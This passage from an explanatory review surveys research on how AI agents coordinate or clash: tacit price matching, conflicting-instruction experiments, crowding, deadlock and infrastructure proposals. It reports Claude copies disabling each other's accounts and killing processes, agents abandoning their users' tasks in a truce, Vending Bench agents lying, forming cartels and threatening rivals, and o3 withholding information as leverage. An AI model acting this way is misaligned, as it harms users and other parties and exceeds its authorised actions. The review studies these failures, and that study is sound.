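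This experiment supports the second view at least as much as the fourth. The agents' interests did partly conflict, but the largest drop occurred between firms with identical costs and aims. Their agents agreed on what a fair bargain was but enforced it in incompatible ways. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) also tested trained pricing agents with an agent they had not trained with. It found an effect but could not separate adaptation to one particular partner from the general difficulty of dealing with a new one.

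Language models may be able to keep prices high without training together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents with identical costs sold goods. Even without direct messages, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. But these were all Claude agents, so the result doesn't show that agents from rival developers would do the same.

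### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Another Anthropic experiment directly tested what happens when agents have incompatible goals. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). They told one copy to rewrite a backend on a fourth machine in Rust, another to rewrite the same backend in Go, and the third to rewrite it in TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

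Copies of every model soon concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They began to interfere with each other's work while protecting their own, and in the worst cases they disabled one another's accounts and shut down one another's processes. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to take any further part.
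- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unresolved, with dozens unresolved for each model. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled most of their conflicts within two hours.

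The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic counted some runs with both Mythos models as truces even though one agent had locked the others out and later reversed this. The two models often used force successfully before they looked for a better solution.

In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted and that they were not under attack. They left written apologies, removed the obstacles they had set up against each other, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of these, the Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid appearing to choose measurements that favoured Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

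The choice of contest can decide the winner, even though a contest sounds impartial, just as the choice of fairness principle decides which depot the delivery agents use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, adds that such a truce leaves two of the three users without what they asked for. The share of truces therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, but is a poor measure of how well they served their users.

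The agents differed only in their instructions, which is the weakest of the usual sources of difference. The experiment shows that agents with identical training can still clash badly, so making agents more alike would not remove this kind of failure. Sharing the machine more carefully would not remove it either, because the backend could end up in only one language, whereas the agents that flooded a job queue in another of Anthropic's experiments could have taken turns.

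The experiment used identical copies, so it doesn't show how agents from different developers would treat each other. Identical copies may find it easier to agree on a truce, because a proposal that seems reasonable to one is likely to seem reasonable to the others. They may also escalate in the same way at the same time. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more in their behavior than its copies did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

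It is also hard to tell how much of the fighting the conflicting goals themselves caused. The agents at first did not know about each other, and in many runs they fought less once they understood the situation. Agents that knew about the conflict from the start might have asked for help sooner.

The percentages also don't measure how often such conflicts happen. The researchers wrote the conflicting instructions and gave the agents administrator rights over the shared machine, which the agents needed to lock each other out. The blog post argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe a specific case.

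### Could better instructions prevent the conflict?

The main objection to the fourth view is that these failures come from the instructions people give the agents. If people tell three agents to do incompatible things and give each the power to stop the others, the agents will probably fight, and the people who deployed them should sort it out. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, calls conflict a "foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. The blog post similarly argues that in Anthropic's experiment, a coordinator with real control over the tasks could have chosen one language before any work began.

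The reply is that often no one person sees all the instructions. Anthropic's researchers wrote all three, so they knew about the conflict in advance. Three users who each gave an agent one of these tasks would have no reason to expect trouble until the agents began undoing each other's work. The agents wouldn't know about the conflict in advance either. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher also quoted by TechRadar, thinks two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. When the agents belong to rival firms, there may be nobody with authority over both, and a negotiating firm has good reason to keep its instructions secret.

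The depot game is a harder case for the objection. Each firm gave its agent a reasonable principle, and either principle would have worked if both firms had used it. Neither firm could have found the mistake by rereading its own instructions, because the principles failed only in combination.

The objection is still partly right, because people can take some precautions without knowing what other agents have been told. They can limit what each agent may change on a shared machine, and tell an agent to stop and ask for help if something keeps undoing its work. Limits on access would have prevented the lockouts in Anthropic's experiment, although the three tasks would still have been incompatible.

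An agent that stops to ask has the same weakness as the flexible agents in the bargaining games, since a more aggressive agent can carry on and win. Training an agent to stand its ground is also risky. Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), gives an example from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic had trained Claude to be more resistant to hostile agents, and had also trained it on business tasks. Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

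## Fifth view: the shared environment has no rules for dividing its resources

Agents with compatible goals can still fail if no rule determines who may use a shared resource and when. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

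An agent that asked less often would probably have lost its place to the others, so better judgement by one agent would not have solved the problem. According to the fifth view, the solution is to change the environment. If the system had given each agent a numbered ticket, the agents would have gained nothing by repeating their requests, however they were trained.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare most current safety research to driver training, and argue that agents will also need the equivalent of traffic lights and roundabouts. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the idea to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. These are restrictions that a designer places on all agents to prevent coordination failures while leaving them otherwise free to act.

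### Why well-informed agents crowd together

Better information does not remove the need for such rules. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave copies of a language model one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down. The agents could not communicate and were told to finish their own jobs.

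In the main tests, the researchers' code played the early rounds, leaving nine unfinished jobs and one last decision. Server A could now process six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B,

jobs completed = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine requests go to A, it completes 6 jobs and B sits idle. If seven go to A and two go to B, they complete 6 + 2 = 8 jobs.

When all nine agents choose A, each has a 6/9 chance of success, and any one of them could have guaranteed it by choosing B instead. But if all nine switch to B for this reason, they complete only min(0, 6) + min(9, 2) = 2 jobs. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, they complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, when that probability is about 74%.

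The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful request to server A, which proved that the server had recovered. The table gives the average number of jobs completed by 24 groups of each model.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
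| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 |

The evidence was correct, and the first four models acted on it. All but five of their 864 decisions went to A, and four of those five were refusals by Opus. This was a large improvement for Sol, whose agents had mostly failed to use the recovered server, but it left B almost idle. Gemini agents lost work in the opposite way, by sending 147 of 216 requests to the smaller server. In a separate test, Haiku agents all still chose A when told that nine jobs remained.

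The agents had identical instructions and information, so they had no reason to choose differently from one another. Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
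|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The runs in the last two columns used the same prompts but assigned them to groups differently. Sol agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they didn't. But agents in groups with a shared number tended to make the same choice as each other, and none of those 24 groups completed all eight jobs, while nine groups with different numbers did. An agent's average behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well a group of its copies will share a resource.

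Haiku agents ignored the numbers until the researchers added a rule that agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest could choose freely. Haiku's average then rose from 6.00 to 7.33 completed jobs. Luna's average fell from 6.25 to 5.25 under the same rule, because more than half of the agents that were free to choose also chose B. When everyone else had to choose A, Sol and Haiku agents followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They still fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied from group to group. A scheduler that assigned each job to a server could have reached eight every time.

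Crowding is harmless when there is enough capacity or time. With n jobs, h rounds left and capacities a and b, the work lost when every agent chooses A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

This gives 8 − 6 = 2 jobs in the main test, 6 − 6 = 0 with only six jobs, and 9 − 9 = 0 with a second round. Haiku's results matched these predictions in every group.

### Agents that are too alike

Giving every agent the same warning about crowding can make the crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two roads. A road used by n of the 50 takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives 60-minute trips. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably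 switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes.

About 96% of the agents now stayed on the crowded road, apparently expecting the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would cut its trip to 26.4 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, even after 100 rounds. Claude and Gemini models also became more reluctant to take the recommended road, but they did not get stuck on the other one. Groups of people who received the same message stayed close to an even split between the roads.

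The same warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 where the rest saw only the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. *Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) proposes that agents pass early signs of crowding through their users' networks of contacts to prevent "digital stampedes", in which millions of agents act on the same plan at once, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The road experiment suggests this could work if different agents receive different signals, but a uniform alert might only move the crowd elsewhere.

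Copies of one model can get in each other's way even when nothing is scarce. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is meant to keep one line of work on shared code separate from the rest, which using the same name for unrelated work defeats. The environment could prevent this by adding each agent's identifier to the branch name.

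Making agents different does not fully solve the problem either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents used small language models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, each from a different developer. Varied agents that adjusted their behaviour with experience almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about half of them, but they overloaded it more often than a baseline of identical agents did when it could serve fewer.

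That baseline had an advantage because each of its agents tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. The varied agents had neither figure. The comparison therefore also shows how useful it is for the environment to tell agents a resource's capacity.

### Deadlock

Suppose two coding agents both need to change the files orders and payments. Each file has a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The first agent takes the lock on orders, the second takes the lock on payments, and each then waits for the lock the other holds. This is called a deadlock, and neither agent can finish, although both followed the rules for using locks.

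Requiring agents to take locks in alphabetical order prevents this deadlock. Both agents then try to lock orders first. One succeeds and goes on to payments, while the other waits without holding anything the first needs. The rule works for any number of agents and files. The agent holding the alphabetically last lock in use can only need later locks, which are all free, so at least one agent can always continue.

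*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic version of this problem, the dining philosophers. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five take the fork on their left, nobody can eat. The agents in each game were copies of the same model. The table shows how often they deadlocked in 20 or 30 games without communication.

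| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than agents moving at random, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models. Claude agents still failed because they waited too much and ran out of time, which also counted as deadlock.

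Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested fixes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst. They told agents in even-numbered seats to take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats to take the left. Deadlocks fell from 90% to zero. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random before taking a fork also eliminated deadlocks, but the group ate only 0.275 meals per time step, compared with 0.733 under the seating rule. Three rounds of messages before each move also worked, but one round barely helped.

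The paper concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. The evidence for the protocol's role is strong, but the paper goes too far in ruling out capability. Under the same protocol, deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model, and the paper tests the seating rule only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The seating rule was a paragraph in the prompt, and the environment did not enforce it. Cursor had coding agents coordinate through a shared file with a lock, and found that a lack of enforcement can be a serious weakness. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. In a later account, Cursor reports that more prompting didn't help. An environment can enforce more than a prompt can, for instance by releasing a lock automatically after a set time.

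Simply abandoning locks creates a different problem. In an example from *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, one coding agent reads a module and starts writing code that depends on it. Before it finishes, a second agent reorganises the module, which breaks the first agent's code. Each agent's work would have been correct on its own.

Ordinary software avoids this by locking the data or by discarding any work that conflicts with a recent change. Lyu and Zhang (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that both methods suit language-model agents poorly because a single task can take minutes. A lock can make other agents wait that long, and discarding work can waste as much time. Their system instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it decide which parts of its work need repair. In ten tests, agents using the system came within 5% of the accuracy of agents working one after another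 and were 1.4 times as fast. The system depends on agents being able to judge the effect of a change, so it moves some of the responsibility back to them.

### Proposals for agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with each other and with everyone else. Several of their proposals apply directly to first meetings:

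- An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry certificates about it. The job queue could then have limited each agent to one request at a time. The ID would also need a link to a person or company, or one user could evade the limit by creating more agents.
- An agent channel is a separate entrance to a service such as a booking site. The service could apply special rules there, and close it in an emergency without shutting out people.
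- A commitment device makes a promise binding, for example by holding a payment until both sides have done their part. Agents could use one to agree not to overuse a resource as long as the others also hold back.
- A rollback undoes an agent's actions. It would help with an assistant that has reserved every table in town, but it can't reverse physical damage.

IDs and commitment devices help only if other parties recognise them, whereas one company can benefit from rollbacks on its own. The tools also differ in whether they make an action impossible, as a lock does, or allow it but punish it afterwards, a distinction drawn in *Institutional AI*. Punishment requires knowing who was responsible, but agents are easy to copy, replace or rename. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore argues that responsibility must rest with an identifiable person or organisation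 that runs the agent.

Törnberg sets out seven principles for institutions that govern large groups of agents, drawing partly on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources. One is that access to a shared benefit should depend on contributing to it. For example, in a scientific journal for AI agents, the people or organisations that run the agents would earn credits when their agents review papers and spend credits to submit papers. Törnberg expects some agents to write superficial reviews just to earn credits, and suggests having other agents review the reviews.

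Much of this does not exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists agent infrastructure among its priorities and describes the tools for detecting and remedying harm as less mature than those for identification and communication. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that current protocols leave a gap in attributing an agent's actions to someone who is legally responsible.

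### Who makes the rules?

Critics can object that rules need an authority to make and enforce them, and that no authority can foresee every use. The owner of a server can impose a queue on its users, but nobody owns the internet or an entire market. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rival firms may build incompatible systems, and that a dominant firm may prefer this because it keeps competitors out. A poor standard can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it, as with the internet's routing protocol, which still lets networks announce false routes. Törnberg adds that the people who run an institution may be biased, or that particular interests may capture it.

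Rules that work well for some agents can be harmful for others. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a game in which three agents with different amounts of wealth must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule decides who is eliminated. The agents in each group were copies of one model, and only the rule changed. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the seven models.

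| Rule after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest | 9% | 37% | 58% |

For every model, the choice of rule changed the share of agents eliminated by at least 22 percentage points, which supports the fifth view. But eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so an authority that tested its rules with one company's agents could choose a bad rule for another's.

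Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 versions of the game. In one version, the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and together need 10. The two richer agents could pay this themselves, but the rule gives them a reason to keep their money in the first round and let the poorest be eliminated.

Roads and computer networks suggest a reply to the objection. A right-of-way rule settles who goes first at a junction without anyone needing to know where the cars are going or who built them. TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, carries emails and web pages, including kinds of page its designers never imagined. Rules like these last because they govern only the situations where users get in each other's way.

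Some useful rules also need little central authority. Programs commonly wait a random time before retrying a failed request so that they don't all retry at once. Browsers warn users about websites that lack HTTPS, the standard for secure connections. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could receive warnings about other agents that lack certain safeguards. Developers would then have a reason to adopt the safeguards even if no law required them.

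The comparison with roads has limits. The driverless taxis in Austin blocked each other on a public street that had traffic laws, so having rules doesn't guarantee that agents can apply them to an awkward case. Rules for sharing resources also can't settle a conflict of goals like the one among the three Claude agents with incompatible instructions.

Törnberg and Chen both respond to the problem of foresight by proposing to test and revise rules. Törnberg proposes running matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Chen would approve a rule only for a particular group of agents in particular circumstances, and continue to monitor it. Chen's approach is practical for a company that controls which agents use its systems, but on an open network, new agents can arrive at any time, and the approval would not cover them.

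## Are more capable models better at working with strangers?

Some of the effort spent agreeing on rules and training agents for teamwork may prove unnecessary. General-purpose language models have learned from much of the same text, so they may already share enough common sense to work with an unfamiliar agent. If so, first interactions should go better with each generation of models, even if nobody works on the problem.

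Others think coordination is a separate skill that developers have to train for. Anthropic, for instance, writes that it "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Aharon and colleagues warn that two models that are each competent alone may fail when paired if they treat different things as obvious.

In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predict that developers will provide this training because splitting a job among several copies of a model saves time and often improves the result. Copies that edit the same code or spreadsheet have to avoid undoing each other's work, and engineers mostly handle this by writing prompts that give each copy a fixed role. Ho and Denain expect training to make such prompts unnecessary, as it did with "let's think step by step", a phrase that users once added to their requests.

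Their argument mainly concerns agents from one provider, and they say the outlook is much less certain for agents from different labs. Training a model with copies of itself is also a form of self-play, which could, by the second view's reasoning, help one firm's agents work together while giving them habits that another firm's agents don't share.

### Where common sense is enough

Language models can do better than agents that learned from scratch when a game has one obvious answer. Hayler and colleagues had five models, each from a different developer, write programs for a small signalling game. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by playing A or C. Two opposite codes each earn the full 10 points, and a safe move that needs no code earns 8. When programs written by different models played together, they averaged 9.53 points, because nearly all of them used A for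 card 1 and C for card 2. Methods that ignore labels, such as other-play, would have scored 8.

The advantage disappears when two answers look obvious. In the original version of this game, only the opposite code, with A for card 2, always earns 10. The average still fell to 6.48, because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order. In a similar game, players could pull a lever that paid 1.01 or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever.

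Results from the full game of Hanabi give the common-sense side some further support. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others scored below 10. They also put one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the averages for o4-mini alone (11.3) and Grok 3 Mini alone (14.9), with nothing like the collapse seen among self-play agents.

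One would expect that if the two models shared an understanding of the game, but the test covered only one pair of models. These teams also can't have gained much from conventions, since off-belief agents that use none average about 21, and agents with few conventions have few that could conflict. Hayler and colleagues add that the scoring was lenient, because teams that ran out of lives kept their points.

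Ramesh and colleagues also found evidence that training for cooperation works. They trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on ratings of moves from Hanabi games, and its Hanabi score rose by 156%. Ten copies of the model also improved at a different game, in which each player picks a number and the total has to match a hidden target. They won about 72% of these games, up from about 61%. Because the players were all copies of the same model, the test doesn't show whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar partners.

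### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues built nine small games, most of them designed around a single difficulty. In one, two agents have to pass each other in a narrow tunnel. In another, they have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each played all nine games with copies of themselves, and both often failed in seven. Because of the cost, when the models chose each move themselves, the researchers tested models from different developers on fewer games, mainly the cat-and-dog game.

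In that game, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall deducts 5 points, and using the light deducts none. If the guesser reads the light correctly with probability p, using it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. This beats the certain 10 − 5 = 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75, and a signaller has no good reason to be that confident about a stranger.

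Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the light in opposite ways and failed together. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that relying on one was risky, but it still tried for the full 10 points. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as an active warning and didn't consider declining to guess, which would have earned a guaranteed 0.5 points.

Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) and OLMo-3-32B-Think (32 billion), did better. As signallers they usually removed the wall, and as guessers they declined to guess from the light alone. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters and comes from the same developer as Qwen3-14B, switched the light on no matter which animal it saw.

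More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 mini's average score with copies of itself fell from 3.23 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.86 at the highest. The researchers found that extra reasoning made the smaller models more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. It made three newer models less likely to do so, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often each one removed the wall.

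| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved more safely than the older GPT-5.2, which removed the wall about 75% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, behaved less safely than the older Gemini 3 Pro, which relied on the light. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as signaller with four different models, which is possible only by removing the wall.

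The small models may have succeeded without understanding the game. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, changed many models' behaviour even though the payoffs stayed the same. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall less often, while the GPT models did so more often with coloured lights. A model that understood why the wall was the best choice would have made that choice in every version.

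### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues then wrote a short text for developers to add to their agents' prompts, with instructions to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by asking whether a different signalling code could have done the same job, or whether two players in identical positions could have swapped roles. This applies the idea behind other-play to language models.

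Four models from different developers played the cat-and-dog game in every combination, five times each. Without the text, mixed pairs averaged 2.9 points. With the text, every pair removed the wall and scored 5 in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average for mixed pairs to 4.8, but individual pairs still ranged from −1 to 7.

Results in the other games were less consistent. This table gives average scores for copies of the same model, without and with the text.

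| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Card signalling, original payoffs | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Fragile bridge | −149.69 | −15.86 | −13.00 | −13.72 |

In the second game, partners have ten rounds to establish a code, and a perfect score is 100. With the text, both models gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored exactly 10 × 5 = 50. The researchers counted a game as a failure only if it scored 49.5 or less. By that measure, the text eliminated failures even though it cut Grok's average score almost in half.

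One agent has to cross the bridge first, and it doesn't matter which. The text discourages interchangeable roles, so copies of Grok 4.1 Fast waited for each other. The share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%. The average score still improved, because the penalty is 1,000 points for a collapse and only one point for a turn spent waiting.

The researchers also had software search for a better text, using two of the games along with programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It advises agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations of what a partner sees. It worked better than the handwritten text when Grok 4.1 Fast played turn by turn.

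Neither text helped much in most games when models wrote a complete program in advance. In the cat-and-dog game, however, the handwritten text raised the average for programs from different developers from −0.51 to 4.46.

Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than rely on brittle conventions. That is reasonable when agents meet once and a mistake would do serious harm. But for two agents that will work together for weeks, never settling on a convention could cause more trouble than a few early misunderstandings. The text also depends less on every agent adopting it in some games than in others. A guesser that can see the animal needs no instructions, so a signaller can safely remove the wall for any sensible partner. In the lever game, choosing the 0.9 lever earns a reward only if the partner also chooses it.

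### Solving a maze in two halves

Real agents can usually talk to each other, so a capable model might use conversation to make up for a lack of shared conventions. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 models. Two agents each saw a six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and their two views together showed the whole maze. They had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked.

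A pair's score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the pair's last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps short of the goal, it scores 0.75. The researchers also gave each model both half-maps to solve alone, which separates the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner.

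Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Larger models and reasoning models generally had smaller drops in performance, though Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 Mini. Small models distilled from larger ones (trained on their outputs) had large drops. In one failed game between copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave each position as row then column, and the second read it as column then row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order.

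Mixed pairs rarely outscored two copies of the stronger model, and their scores depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it typically defined a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When the weaker model opened with a vague message, o3 tended to copy that style.

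Davidson and colleagues found that scores rose substantially when o3 wrote only the first message and a copy of the weaker model then took its place. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with their own copies than together, so the unfamiliar partner itself seems to have been the problem in that pairing. Across the experiment, the odds of a disagreement were 0.60 times as high in same-model pairs as in mixed pairs. But disagreement wasn't always harmful. Grok 3 Mini often challenged its partner's mistakes and kept most of its score when paired with weaker models.

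The maze results are the best evidence that more capable models cooperate better, but they cover only models from 2025 or earlier. They also show that a capable model may not compensate for a weak partner, even when it can veto every bad move.

### When a capable model withholds information

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed almost every obstacle to cooperation except the decision to help. Ten copies of a model played a 20-round game. Each copy always had two tasks, each requiring several pieces of information held by other copies. Copies could send information without penalty, a public list showed which copy held each piece, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue.

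An agent can request what it needs in one round and complete the task in the next. With perfect play, 10 agents each completing 2 tasks per two-round cycle would finish about 200 tasks in 10 cycles. Simple programs following this plan completed 204. Copies of o3 completed 17% of that number, while copies of the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic replies, an agent only had to ask for information and submit its tasks. With automatic requests, it only had to answer other agents and submit. The table gives results as a share of perfect play.

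| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic replies | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

GPT-4.1 mini struggled with the task itself, but o3 did almost perfectly when others answered automatically and very badly when the group depended on o3's answers. In about 39% of its private notes, o3 explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such discussion.

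A payment worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure raised its output by 83%.

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, but automating the requests cut its output from 50% to 17%. A tendency not to share would also have lowered its response rate without automation, so the volume of automatic requests may have confused it.

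Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, because the correlation between a model's general rating and its result was only 0.16. But with eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The experiment does show that a capable model can be a poor partner. It doesn't show how the agents would have treated strangers, because all the agents in each group were copies of each other.

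### Newer models in larger teams

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude by having teams of 10 to 80 copies build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents worked for 12 hours with a shared forum and code repository. The researchers measured how many proposed code changes each team merged into the main version and how much of each agent's work was in files that other agents had also written.

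In teams of 80, the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but left most of them open, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, both shared files and merged most of its changes. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

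Newer models coordinated better, but general ability doesn't explain how the models ranked. In another team task, Mythos Preview found 266 software vulnerabilities and Opus 4.8 found 41, yet Mythos Preview largely avoided shared files when building the game. Newer Claude models also reached truces more often when they had conflicting instructions. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this improvement came from training for teamwork.

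In another of its tests, four agents, again all copies of the same model, had to combine what each knew to choose the better of two options. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. But nearly all the models could find the answer when one agent had all the facts.

### When difference helps

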